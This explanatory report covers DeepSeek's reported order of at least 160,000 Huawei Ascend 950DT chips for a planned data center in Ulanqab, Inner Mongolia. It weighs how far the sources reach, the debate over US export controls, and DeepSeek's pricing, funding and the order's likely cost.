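# DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia

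## What was reported about the cluster, and by whom

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported on September 4, 2026, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a large data center in Inner Mongolia. According to the report, DeepSeek wants the chips for running its models and does not currently plan to create new models on them. On July 30, Bloomberg had placed the data center in Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, and reported a planned capacity of one gigawatt, with at least part of it in operation by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed either report, but it has advertised since April for people to build and run data centers in Ulanqab.

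### DeepSeek, Huawei and the chips

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Hangzhou-based company DeepSeek, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when it alarmed US investors by releasing an open-source language model that rivaled the leading American ones and had reportedly been trained with a fraction of the computing (Oladimeji, 2026). Much of the Chinese coverage therefore overstates how far the Ulanqab data center breaks with a frugal past. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022 and spent over 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The new project is larger, and DeepSeek now has more money. It closed its first round of outside funding in June 2026,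 raising about 50 billion yuan, as 孙 (2026) reported for Beijing Daily in *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？*.

Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, designs the Ascend AI chips, which are among the main Chinese alternatives to those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. DeepSeek and Huawei already work together. In April, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek had spent months with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer rewriting parts of the code of V4, a model it had not yet released.

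The Ascend 950DT is an accelerator, a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. A language model consists of a great many numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of chips share this work and must keep exchanging their results. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The parameters then stay fixed, and separate groups of chips can serve separate users, so 160,000 chips bought for inference need not all work as one machine.

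The Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 for both inference and training, according to *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese computer trade site 电脑商情在线. Memory speed matters as much as arithmetic speed because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to read parameters from memory again for each piece. High-bandwidth memory speeds up these reads by stacking memory chips and placing them right beside the processor. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips into one system, so 160,000 chips would make between nineteen and twenty SuperPoDs of that size.

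US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Nvidia cannot legally sell its most capable accelerators in China. A Chinese company that wants computing on this scale at home has few suppliers besides Huawei, and the controls on memory and equipment make it harder for Huawei to meet the demand.

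### From job advertisements to a chip count

The public record begins in April 2026, when DeepSeek's hiring page first listed Ulanqab as a place of work, alongside Hangzhou and Beijing. The company sought a senior delivery manager and a senior operations engineer for data centers, at 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a month with fourteen monthly salaries a year, according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), a column reposted by a Chinese business site. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* described duties that ran from the start of a project through construction to delivery and operation. Its headline went further than the advertisements, since a company that rents server halls may also want its own staff on site. The analyst Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, concluded more modestly that DeepSeek was expanding its data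 center presence in the region. Bloomberg had reported the same expansion that month, and the company's own advertisement supported that report.

On June 9 readers of DeepSeek's website noticed an opening in Hangzhou for an engineer to plan data centers. The engineer would help plan and build infrastructure ranging from megawatts to gigawatts. 量子位's *DeepSeek开招土木老哥* reproduces the advertisement at length. The duties include planning whole campuses, reviewing power, cooling and network designs, and assessing newer techniques such as liquid cooling. DeepSeek told applicants that their decisions could affect tens of thousands of GPUs (the common name for accelerators) and hundreds of thousands of servers.

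A person in the industry was more cautious in comments to Shanghai Securities News, which 东方财富网's *新信号！DeepSeek招人 将建设GW级数据中心？* (2026) republished. This person said the job opening made it more likely, but did not confirm, that DeepSeek would build for itself, because customers who commission data centers from others also need such a planner, and the big internet companies outsource more than 80 percent of their needs. The same person warned about the word "gigawatt", saying that China had no single 1,000-megawatt project at the time, that the figures in circulation usually added up a whole campus or several projects, and that one data center typically came to 30 to 50 megawatts.

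Bloomberg's report of July 30 was the first to give a size and a date for DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab. According to the Chinese summary in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek planned to add one gigawatt there, partly by building a new facility and partly by leasing capacity from other companies. Two people said the target for the first part was late 2027 or early 2028. One gigawatt would far exceed anything a Chinese company then had in operation, though American companies had projects of three and five gigawatts. It was not known which chips the site would use, and DeepSeek had not answered a request for comment. A few days later, The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* reported that the cost and construction schedule were also unknown.

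DeepSeek was by then advertising for a whole data center team in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. On August 12, Ma reported in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* that the company wanted electrical and civil engineers as well as specialists in heating, ventilation and energy. The job notice is the closest DeepSeek has come to announcing the project, but press accounts differ on whether it commits the company to building a gigawatt-scale campus. In 凤凰网科技's paraphrase, recruits will take part in building one. TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, describes listings that refer to sites "ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses", which could simply describe the range of work the team may handle. Neither account ties the campus to Ulanqab.

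Bloomberg first reported the chip order on September 4, in "DeepSeek Plans Big Huawei AI Chip Order to Power New Data Center". The fullest retelling is *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. According to that article, DeepSeek would deploy at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips, making the installation one of the largest known Ascend clusters. DeepSeek did not currently plan to train on them, although Huawei had designed the chip with training in mind. The article also reported that DeepSeek would gladly buy more of Huawei's best chips, but Huawei was short of high-end memory and other components and had other customers to supply, so filling the order might take more than a year. The 160,000 chips would provide only part of the computing at the site, which was designed at gigawatt scale and which DeepSeek might expand further.

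### How far the sources reach

DeepSeek has said publicly that it is hiring people to build and run data centers, that some of them will work in Ulanqab, and that it envisions gigawatt-scale infrastructure. Its job advertisements, as the press describes them, do not give the number of chips, the supplier or an opening date. Those details all come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

TechNode, Outlook Business and Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) all credit the report of 160,000 chips to Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm it. Global Times, a Chinese state outlet, did not confirm the July story either. In August, its *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) said only that DeepSeek was "reportedly" planning a center in Ulanqab.

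The local government is a possible exception. According to the column on 虎嗅网, an article on the Ulanqab city website described DeepSeek's arrival as "not an isolated case", and the city's big data bureau listed the company with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as having model-training projects there. The columnist infers that DeepSeek was already using other companies' server halls in Ulanqab, and that the news in July was its decision to build its own. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The city website also cited DeepSeek's job advertisement in May, so the officials may have been relying partly on the same public notice as everyone else. DeepSeek's presence in the city also doesn't show how many chips it will buy, or from whom.

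The evidence for the site is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order. DeepSeek was recruiting for Ulanqab more than three months before Bloomberg described a data center there, and its mention of gigawatts in June is consistent with the size Bloomberg reported in July. No comparable evidence supports the figure of 160,000 chips or the choice of the 950DT. The collaboration on V4 only makes Huawei a likely supplier.

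According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance registered a subsidiary in Ulanqab with 400 million yuan of capital, Alibaba updated the official filing for an extension of its data center there in April, and the data center operator GDS signed an agreement with the city government in June. The press accounts of DeepSeek's plan cite no such document. 凤凰网科技 mentions a third-party list of projects approved by the local authorities, which includes more than ten companies, but does not place DeepSeek among them. The Next Web pointed out that it is also unknown whether DeepSeek and Huawei have signed a contract. Such documents may still exist, since DeepSeek could have registered a subsidiary under an unfamiliar name, as ByteDance did with Yanbei Zhiwei, and any capacity it leases would probably appear under the landlord's name.

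On October 13, 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) described 22 computing projects under construction in Ulanqab's high-tech zone, with nearly 30,000 workers, and repeated the figure of 160,000 chips, again citing people familiar with the matter. *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026), published that autumn in the state magazine Beijing Review, reported DeepSeek's hiring in the city. Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026), reported from Ulanqab at the end of October, gave Huawei, Apple, Alibaba, Kuaishou and ByteDance as examples of technology companies established there, but did not include DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the site as "Planned", at an undisclosed location. As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported any confirmation from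 DeepSeek or Huawei, any signed contract, or any permit in DeepSeek's name.

### Errors in the retelling

Some accounts of Bloomberg's story changed details that matter for any estimate based on it. Bloomberg's sources said "at least" 160,000 chips, but some summaries left out "at least". The Next Web reported that neither the number nor the model of the chips was known, though other accounts of the same Bloomberg report give both.

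快科技's September headline said the cluster would be the largest Ascend cluster, but the article itself said "one of the largest known". The article's wording is right, since large Huawei installations already exist. *Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a site that Huawei operates near Hohhot, also in Inner Mongolia, with computing power equal to an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI projects that this will grow to 141,000 by early 2028, about when DeepSeek hopes to have the first part of its own site running. Huawei and its other customers will keep building while DeepSeek waits for its chips, so even a cluster that would be the largest today might not be the largest by the time it is finished.

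Huawei may need a year or more to deliver the chips. This is a forecast, not a postponement, because nobody had published an earlier delivery date. It is also consistent with the July report. If deliveries begin when the chip is released in the last quarter of 2026 and take a little over a year, they will finish in late 2027 or early 2028, when DeepSeek wants to open the first part of the site.

快科技 reported in an October headline that Liang Wenfeng was spending 40 billion yuan on Ulanqab. In the article, the outlet reached that figure by multiplying 160,000 chips by a price reported in the media, which works out at about 250,000 yuan a chip. The calculation leaves out buildings and power equipment. DeepSeek has neither announced such a budget nor spent it. The figure is still useful as a rough guide to scale, since it equals about four fifths of what the company raised in June.

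电脑商情在线 added that DeepSeek and Huawei would jointly define the design of the linked systems, a claim missing from the other accounts of the September report. The Russian hardware site ServerNews incorrectly placed Ulanqab northeast of Beijing in *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026).

Several Chinese articles treat the chips and the gigawatt as one quantity, writing of "one gigawatt of computing power". But a gigawatt measures electricity, and this figure is for the whole planned site, including whatever DeepSeek leases from others. The 160,000 chips are one purchase for part of that site. Dividing the gigawatt by 160,000 therefore doesn't give the power each chip draws, and the order isn't all that DeepSeek intends to run in Ulanqab. It is also unclear whether construction has begun, since TechNode and Outlook Business write that DeepSeek "is building"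 a data center, while 快科技 writes that it plans to build one.

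## Two opposed views of what the plan says about US export controls

People who think US export controls have backfired can cite the very large order in the plan Bloomberg reported as evidence that a leading Chinese AI company is turning to Huawei, while people who think the controls work can cite the long wait for the chips as evidence that Huawei can't keep up. Both camps formed long before September, and the clearest statements of their reasoning are about Chinese chips in general, not about Ulanqab.

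### The case that the controls are building a rival to Nvidia

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued this at length on April 15, 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. DeepSeek was about to release V4, and Huang said the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be a "horrible outcome for our nation". In September The Next Web applied the phrase to the Ulanqab order. Huang worried less about who supplies one data center than about which chips the world's AI models run best on. Earlier in the interview he used the same words for a future in which open-source AI runs only on foreign chips and closed AI runs on American ones.

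The argument is that Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, and Huawei can spend the proceeds on better ones. Nvidia has lost most of its once very large share of the Chinese market, which Huang calls the second-largest computing market in the world. The Ulanqab order alone would bring Huawei about 40 billion yuan at the price Chinese media have reported, and some of that money would reach its suppliers. American Affairs describes Huawei as the center of a network of roughly two thousand companies, along with about thirty organizations working on advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that this network would make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028.

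Huang cares even more about developers. He estimates that half of the world's AI developers are in China. Most of them have learned to program with CUDA, Nvidia's software. Without Nvidia's chips, they have to learn CANN, Huawei's counterpart, and tune their models to Ascend. A model tuned for one maker's chips runs less well on another's until engineers rework it. Huang compared the effect to x86 and ARM, two families of processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software depends on them.

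Events since April support this part of the argument. V4 came out tuned for Huawei's Ascend 950, and Chinese cloud companies then ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips, as The Next Web reported. Two people told the news site The Information that DeepSeek was helping to shape Huawei's future chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*). The firmest evidence is the two companies' public announcement on October 1 that they would develop chip software together (Rao, 2026, *Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software*).

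Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up with Nvidia this decade, but it explains why such a partnership could matter. AI companies push chips to their limits and find faults in the software. The chipmaker fixes these faults and learns what future models will need, and the improved chips help its customers build better models. Nvidia gained much of its software lead this way. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese labs and Huawei could start a similar "flywheel", but that it has barely begun and that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

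The last step in Huang's argument is export. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, and if they run best on Ascend, he argues, buyers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will have a reason to buy Ascend too. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors the controls, puts Chinese models' share of the tokens (fragments of text) processed by models worldwide at about 1 percent in 2025 and about 30 percent in 2026. But a model that anyone can download can also run on Nvidia's chips, so this growth doesn't by itself lead to sales for Huawei.

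Patel doubted that customers would get locked in. American labs already run their models on several makers' chips; Anthropic uses Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's. Huang replied that moving models between chips takes a great deal of work and that buyers abroad will prefer whatever runs best out of the box. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary customers, but it doesn't fit well with his own fear. If DeepSeek could rework V4 for Ascend in a matter of months, a company with similar engineers could move a model back. Huawei has also made its hardware more like Nvidia's. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 supports CUDA's execution model, which should make programs easier to move in either direction.

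Nvidia would profit directly if the US loosened the controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang "of course wants to sell his chips to China". Huang has also become a less credible witness. He resigned on November 12 after a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that US authorities are investigating over chip smuggling, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, according to Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026). House investigators then questioned him for twelve hours. Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness* that a leading Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling to China. Huang has not changed his mind on exports. He warned in December that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according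 to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Like Huang, the national security outlet The Cipher Brief argues in *Export Controls Backfire* that the controls have greatly sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. It adds that the drive is decades old, which makes it hard to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused.

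### The case that the controls are holding

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is among the most prominent defenders of the controls. He spent a decade at the State Department and worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he is defending policies of an administration he served. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council in December 2025, he argued that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told Congress much the same in June 2026. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach seventeen by 2027, and he attributed much of that gap to the controls. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in December that the US should sell China neither powerful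 chips nor the equipment to make them, as EconoTimes reported. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei also has a commercial interest.

They start from the fact that the controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to use older ones. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, Nvidia's supplier. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain flaws, so SMIC would have to discard more of them.

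Memory is the tighter limit for now. New US rules in December 2024 cut China off from foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had stocked up beforehand, but Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT, which are only starting to produce it in quantity. Huawei has designed its chip range around the shortage. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory, which leaves the scarcer, faster kind for the 950DT, the chip DeepSeek wants.

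So even a customer that helps design Huawei's chips has to wait for them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already identified high-end memory as the bottleneck a year before Bloomberg's sources mentioned a shortage, which makes this explanation more credible. (This is Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, not the podcaster.) Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. Huang told the podcaster that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but Epoch AI and FDD Action both put the number for 2025 at about 800,000.

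The controls account for only part of the shortage. Memory is scarce worldwide, and Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is lowering the memory specifications of its next flagship chip. Without the controls, Huawei could bid for Korean memory, but it would have to bid against Nvidia.

Defenders add that DeepSeek still needs Nvidia for its hardest work, training new models. Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek has no current plan to train on the Ulanqab chips, and Epoch AI recounts an earlier attempt to train a model on Ascend that failed even with help from Huawei's engineers. This is the weakest part of their case because it could soon be out of date. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek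 Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In June a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained a DeepSeek model on 1,000 older Ascend chips, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

### Would more Nvidia chips slow Huawei?

Huang treats a sale that Nvidia loses as a sale that Huawei gains. This is wrong if Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies want 3 million accelerators in a year and Huawei can make 1.5 million. If Nvidia is allowed to sell them 1 million, they still want 2 million more, so Huawei still sells all 1.5 million. Huawei would lose sales only if Nvidia could sell more than the 1.5 million accelerators that Huawei cannot supply.

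Meanwhile, China would have a million more good accelerators, which is what defenders of the controls worry about. McGuire describes the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell, as far better for training than anything else available in China. Patel told Huang that Chinese AI executives say a lack of computing power holds them back, so every additional chip helps them. Patel also saw a tension between Huang's claims that Chinese companies would do just as well without Nvidia and that they would choose Nvidia if they could. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. With that answer he explains why Chinese companies buy Ascend chips, but he also concedes that they would be better off with Nvidia's.

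A version of Huang's argument could still hold. The controls may raise Huawei's income even if they don't raise the number of chips it sells, because a supplier without competitors can charge more. The reported price of a 950DT is 250,000 yuan, or somewhat over $35,000. Epoch AI found no authoritative price and assumed about $20,000. It estimated that Nvidia's far more powerful B300 costs about $40,000. These figures are too rough to prove that Huawei is charging a premium, and the reported price may cover more than the bare chip.

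It is less clear what the extra money can buy. Huawei can't spend it on the lithography machines and foreign memory that the controls block, except by smuggling. But it can spend it on things the controls allow. Epoch AI finds that China can still import most of the tools for hybrid bonding, a way of joining pieces of silicon face to face. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack two layers of circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area. It does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip before 2030, so money from the Ulanqab order spent on hybrid bonding would take years to improve Ascend chips.

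Huang's argument is stronger when it concerns developers. A company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to pay engineers to rewrite its programs for CANN, regardless of how many chips Huawei sells. Epoch AI notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. If the controls have already pushed DeepSeek into joint software work with Huawei, they may have made Huawei a stronger competitor without increasing its chip output.

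These arguments assume that Beijing would let the Nvidia chips in. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Chinese government told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, while US rules required the exported chips to stay in China. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Beijing can thus give Huawei a protected market whatever Washington does. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing turned against Nvidia because Washington had shown that it could cut off supply. If they are right, the controls harmed Nvidia's position in China, but lifting them now may not repair it. Huang partly conceded this to Patel, saying that it was "not too late" but that the shift had "already happened".

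### Is the shortage only a delay?

Defenders of the controls don't generally claim they will stop China for good. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that the controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Patel thought a delay could be worth having. In April Anthropic had held back its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel argued that American companies got time to repair those flaws because an American lab had reached this level first, thanks to its greater computing power. Huang replied that China already had enough chips to train such a model and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it had electricity to spare.

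How long the delay lasts depends on what happens when Chinese memory becomes plentiful. Epoch AI modeled this by comparing Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In the model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from about three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in total computing of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. The shortage holding up DeepSeek's order would then be temporary, but most of Nvidia's lead would remain.

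These estimates compare arithmetic performance in the FP8 number format. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the Ulanqab cluster for inference, where memory speed often matters more. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead will shrink from 71 to 1 in 2026 to 32 to 1 in 2028. DeepSeek also needs only enough chips to serve its own users, which a supplier can provide even if it is very far behind Nvidia. Defenders of the controls who compare Huawei only with Nvidia can therefore be right about the gap and still underestimate what a Chinese company can do with Huawei's growing output.

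The length of the delay could also change. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* points out that CXMT relies on American and Japanese equipment, so the shortage could last longer if equipment rules tighten or end sooner if enforcement loosens. AI Central reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC plans to double its capacity for one advanced class of chips in 2026 and has begun trial production of a better one.

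### Where the predictions differ

The reported order fits both views. If the controls are building up Huawei, one would expect a Chinese lab that can't rely on Nvidia to place a very large order with Huawei and help improve its chips. If the controls are holding Huawei back, one would expect the lab to have to wait for the chips and to use them for easier work first. The waiting list also fits both views, because it could come from a shortage of parts or from rapid growth in Huawei's business. Later events should give better evidence for choosing between the two.

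Nvidia deliveries could provide the first test of the two views. In November a House committee said that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. The approved chips may never arrive. If they do and Huang is right, Huawei should have to cut its prices or lose orders, and Chinese labs should put less work into CANN. If Huawei still sells every chip at the same price, the sales will mainly have given China more computing power. If Beijing keeps the chips out, there will be no such test.

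Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028 will also matter, as Chinese memory makers expand. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will supply about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A figure of 10 percent or more would mean that the controls no longer capped Huawei's production, or that smugglers were evading them on an enormous scale.

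After the 950DTs arrive, DeepSeek's choice of chips for training its next major model will be another sign of which view is right. If it switches to Ascend while it could still get Nvidia chips, Huang's warning about developers will look well founded. If it keeps training on Nvidia chips and uses Ascend to serve users, the defenders of the controls will have been right that it depends on Nvidia.

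The evidence on Ascend exports will probably take longest to appear. Huang expects foreign buyers to choose Ascend because open Chinese models will run better on it than on Nvidia's chips. Patel pointed out that those buyers would have to prefer Huawei's older manufacturing technology to chips that are several generations ahead. Defenders of the controls also expect Huawei to have few chips to export, because customers like DeepSeek will still be waiting for theirs.

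## The view that DeepSeek is buying the capacity it can get

A less political reading of the plan is that DeepSeek has more demand than it can serve and is buying chips from the supplier available to it. On this view, the order is a business decision and is weak evidence about whether US export controls work. No one as prominent as Jensen Huang or Chris McGuire has advocated this view. It rests on DeepSeek's statements about its prices, on its fundraising, and on Bloomberg's sources, who said the company would buy more of Huawei's best chips if Huawei could deliver them.

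### The shortage behind V4-Pro's price

DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash on April 24, 2026. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn, so each running copy of Pro takes up far more memory. DeepSeek said Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much of the service it could offer. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's linked Ascend 950 systems arrived in large quantities in the second half of the year. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro AI* carried Reuters' account of this statement, and 电脑商情在线 reported the same points in September with the news of the Ulanqab order.

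At launch, V4-Pro cost 24 yuan ($3.48) per million output tokens, already much less than the $30 and $25 that OpenAI and Anthropic charged, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek soon offered a 75 percent discount and made it permanent in May, lowering the price to 6 yuan. Digital Pakistan noted that DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend 950 chips had made the cut possible.

In August the price went back up. DeepSeek announced on August 13 that it would charge half as much in quiet hours as in busy ones. Output from V4-Pro now cost 27 yuan per million tokens in busy hours and 13.5 yuan in quiet ones. The steepest increase, to twelve times the old price, applied to input that DeepSeek's servers had recently processed and still stored. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？API最高涨11倍* that DeepSeek said it introduced the scheme to allocate its resources more sensibly, and encouraged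 customers to move their work to quieter hours. Some users told 刘 they hoped new Ascend chips would soon reach the market in large numbers so that DeepSeek could cut its prices again.

They were still waiting in late October. DeepSeek's online price list, *Models & Pricing*, then showed V4-Pro at $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times, unchanged from September. The peak price was somewhat higher than the launch price that DeepSeek had expected to reduce. Flash had become slightly cheaper since September, after DeepSeek replaced it with a newer version. No later cut to V4-Pro's price had come to light by early December.

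DeepSeek did not loosen its service limits either. A customer could have 500 requests to V4-Pro in progress at once, compared with 2,500 for Flash. *DeepSeek API*, a page on a site that compares AI subscriptions, listed the same limits while the 6-yuan price still applied.

All this fits a company that is short of chips, but prices are a poor measure of how short. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's price by three quarters within weeks of announcing the shortage, probably to win customers, and there is no sign that new chips had arrived in the meantime. In August it also raised the price for quiet hours, when it presumably had chips to spare, so it must have wanted more revenue as well as a more even load. DeepSeek could also reasonably charge more for the August model because it was an improved version, released almost a month late according to 财新网's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026). The unchanged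 limit of 500 requests applies to each customer, so DeepSeek may have added much capacity and used it to serve more customers. It also still offered V4-Pro free in its own app, and a company desperately short of chips would probably have restricted that access.

The Ulanqab order can't be the supply that DeepSeek was counting on in April, because DeepSeek expected that supply in the second half of 2026 and the data center will open in late 2027 at the earliest. Unless Huawei delivers some of the 160,000 chips to another site first, any price cut before the opening will have to depend on other Ascend systems. The order seems intended more for the demand DeepSeek expects in 2028.

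### The money for the order

DeepSeek earns most of its revenue by charging businesses and developers to use its models in their own programs. By September its sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, more than double that of a few months earlier, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), which cited The Information. Liang Wenfeng told investors that the price increase had not driven customers away. He had a reason to reassure them, since he was seeking their money, but the growth in sales supports his claim, at least for the first weeks after the increase.

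A billion dollars a year would not pay for the cluster and everything else DeepSeek does. The company had refused outside investment for years, but accepted it as computing costs and competition for staff increased its need for capital. Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the June round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued the company at over $50 billion. Liang invested the most, 20 billion yuan. 杨 (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, listed 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. Most investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, so they received no votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years.

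The second round was about twice as large. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, then about 100 billion, and was close to completing the round in October. Company registration records showed the new investors in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* put the total at about 105.5 billion yuan, citing earlier reports, and the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount. If the reports are right, it raised roughly 155 billion yuan ($23 billion) across the two rounds in about five months.

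Bloomberg reported the chip order between the two rounds. At 40 billion yuan, the higher of the two published estimates, the order would equal about a quarter of the rounds' combined total.

### What 160,000 chips would cost

The lower estimate is $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. It appeared on September 6 in AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article from the Taiwanese site TechNews. The higher estimate, from 快科技 in October, is more than 40 billion yuan, or about 250,000 yuan a chip. At late-2026 exchange rates, that is roughly $6 billion, or $37,000 a chip, more than twice the lower estimate.

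Neither outlet attributes its price to Huawei or DeepSeek. AsiaAI.FYI calls $16,000 approximate and does not explain the figure. 快科技 refers only to the "latest quotes" in the media and calls the total a nominal purchase price.

The two prices, $16,000 and 250,000 yuan, may not be for the same product. In the spring, as Huawei was starting mass production of the 950PR, ByteDance reportedly ordered 350,000 Ascend 950 chips for about 40 billion yuan, or about $17,000 each. If the $16,000 comes from orders like this one, it is probably too low for a 950DT, which has more expensive memory. The 250,000 yuan could be too high, because a quoted price often includes a share of the server around the chip, and a customer buying 160,000 chips can usually negotiate a discount. Epoch AI's assumption of about $20,000 a chip would make the order worth $3.2 billion. The range from $2.6 billion to $6 billion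 therefore fairly reflects what outsiders know, and there is no good reason to prefer its midpoint.

Neither sum covers buildings or power equipment. The cluster also needs cooling, ordinary processors to manage the accelerators, and switches and cables to connect them, though the higher price may already cover some of this. 快科技 puts the price of renewable power for Ulanqab's data centers at 0.35 to 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so electricity for the whole planned site would cost a little over 3 billion yuan a year if it ran constantly at a full gigawatt.

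Estimates of the chips' cost range from about two and a half to about six times DeepSeek's annual sales at the September rate. DeepSeek is therefore betting that its sales will keep growing quickly until the cluster is running. This motive is commercial, but less cautious than meeting today's demand.

### Leased capacity and a chip of its own

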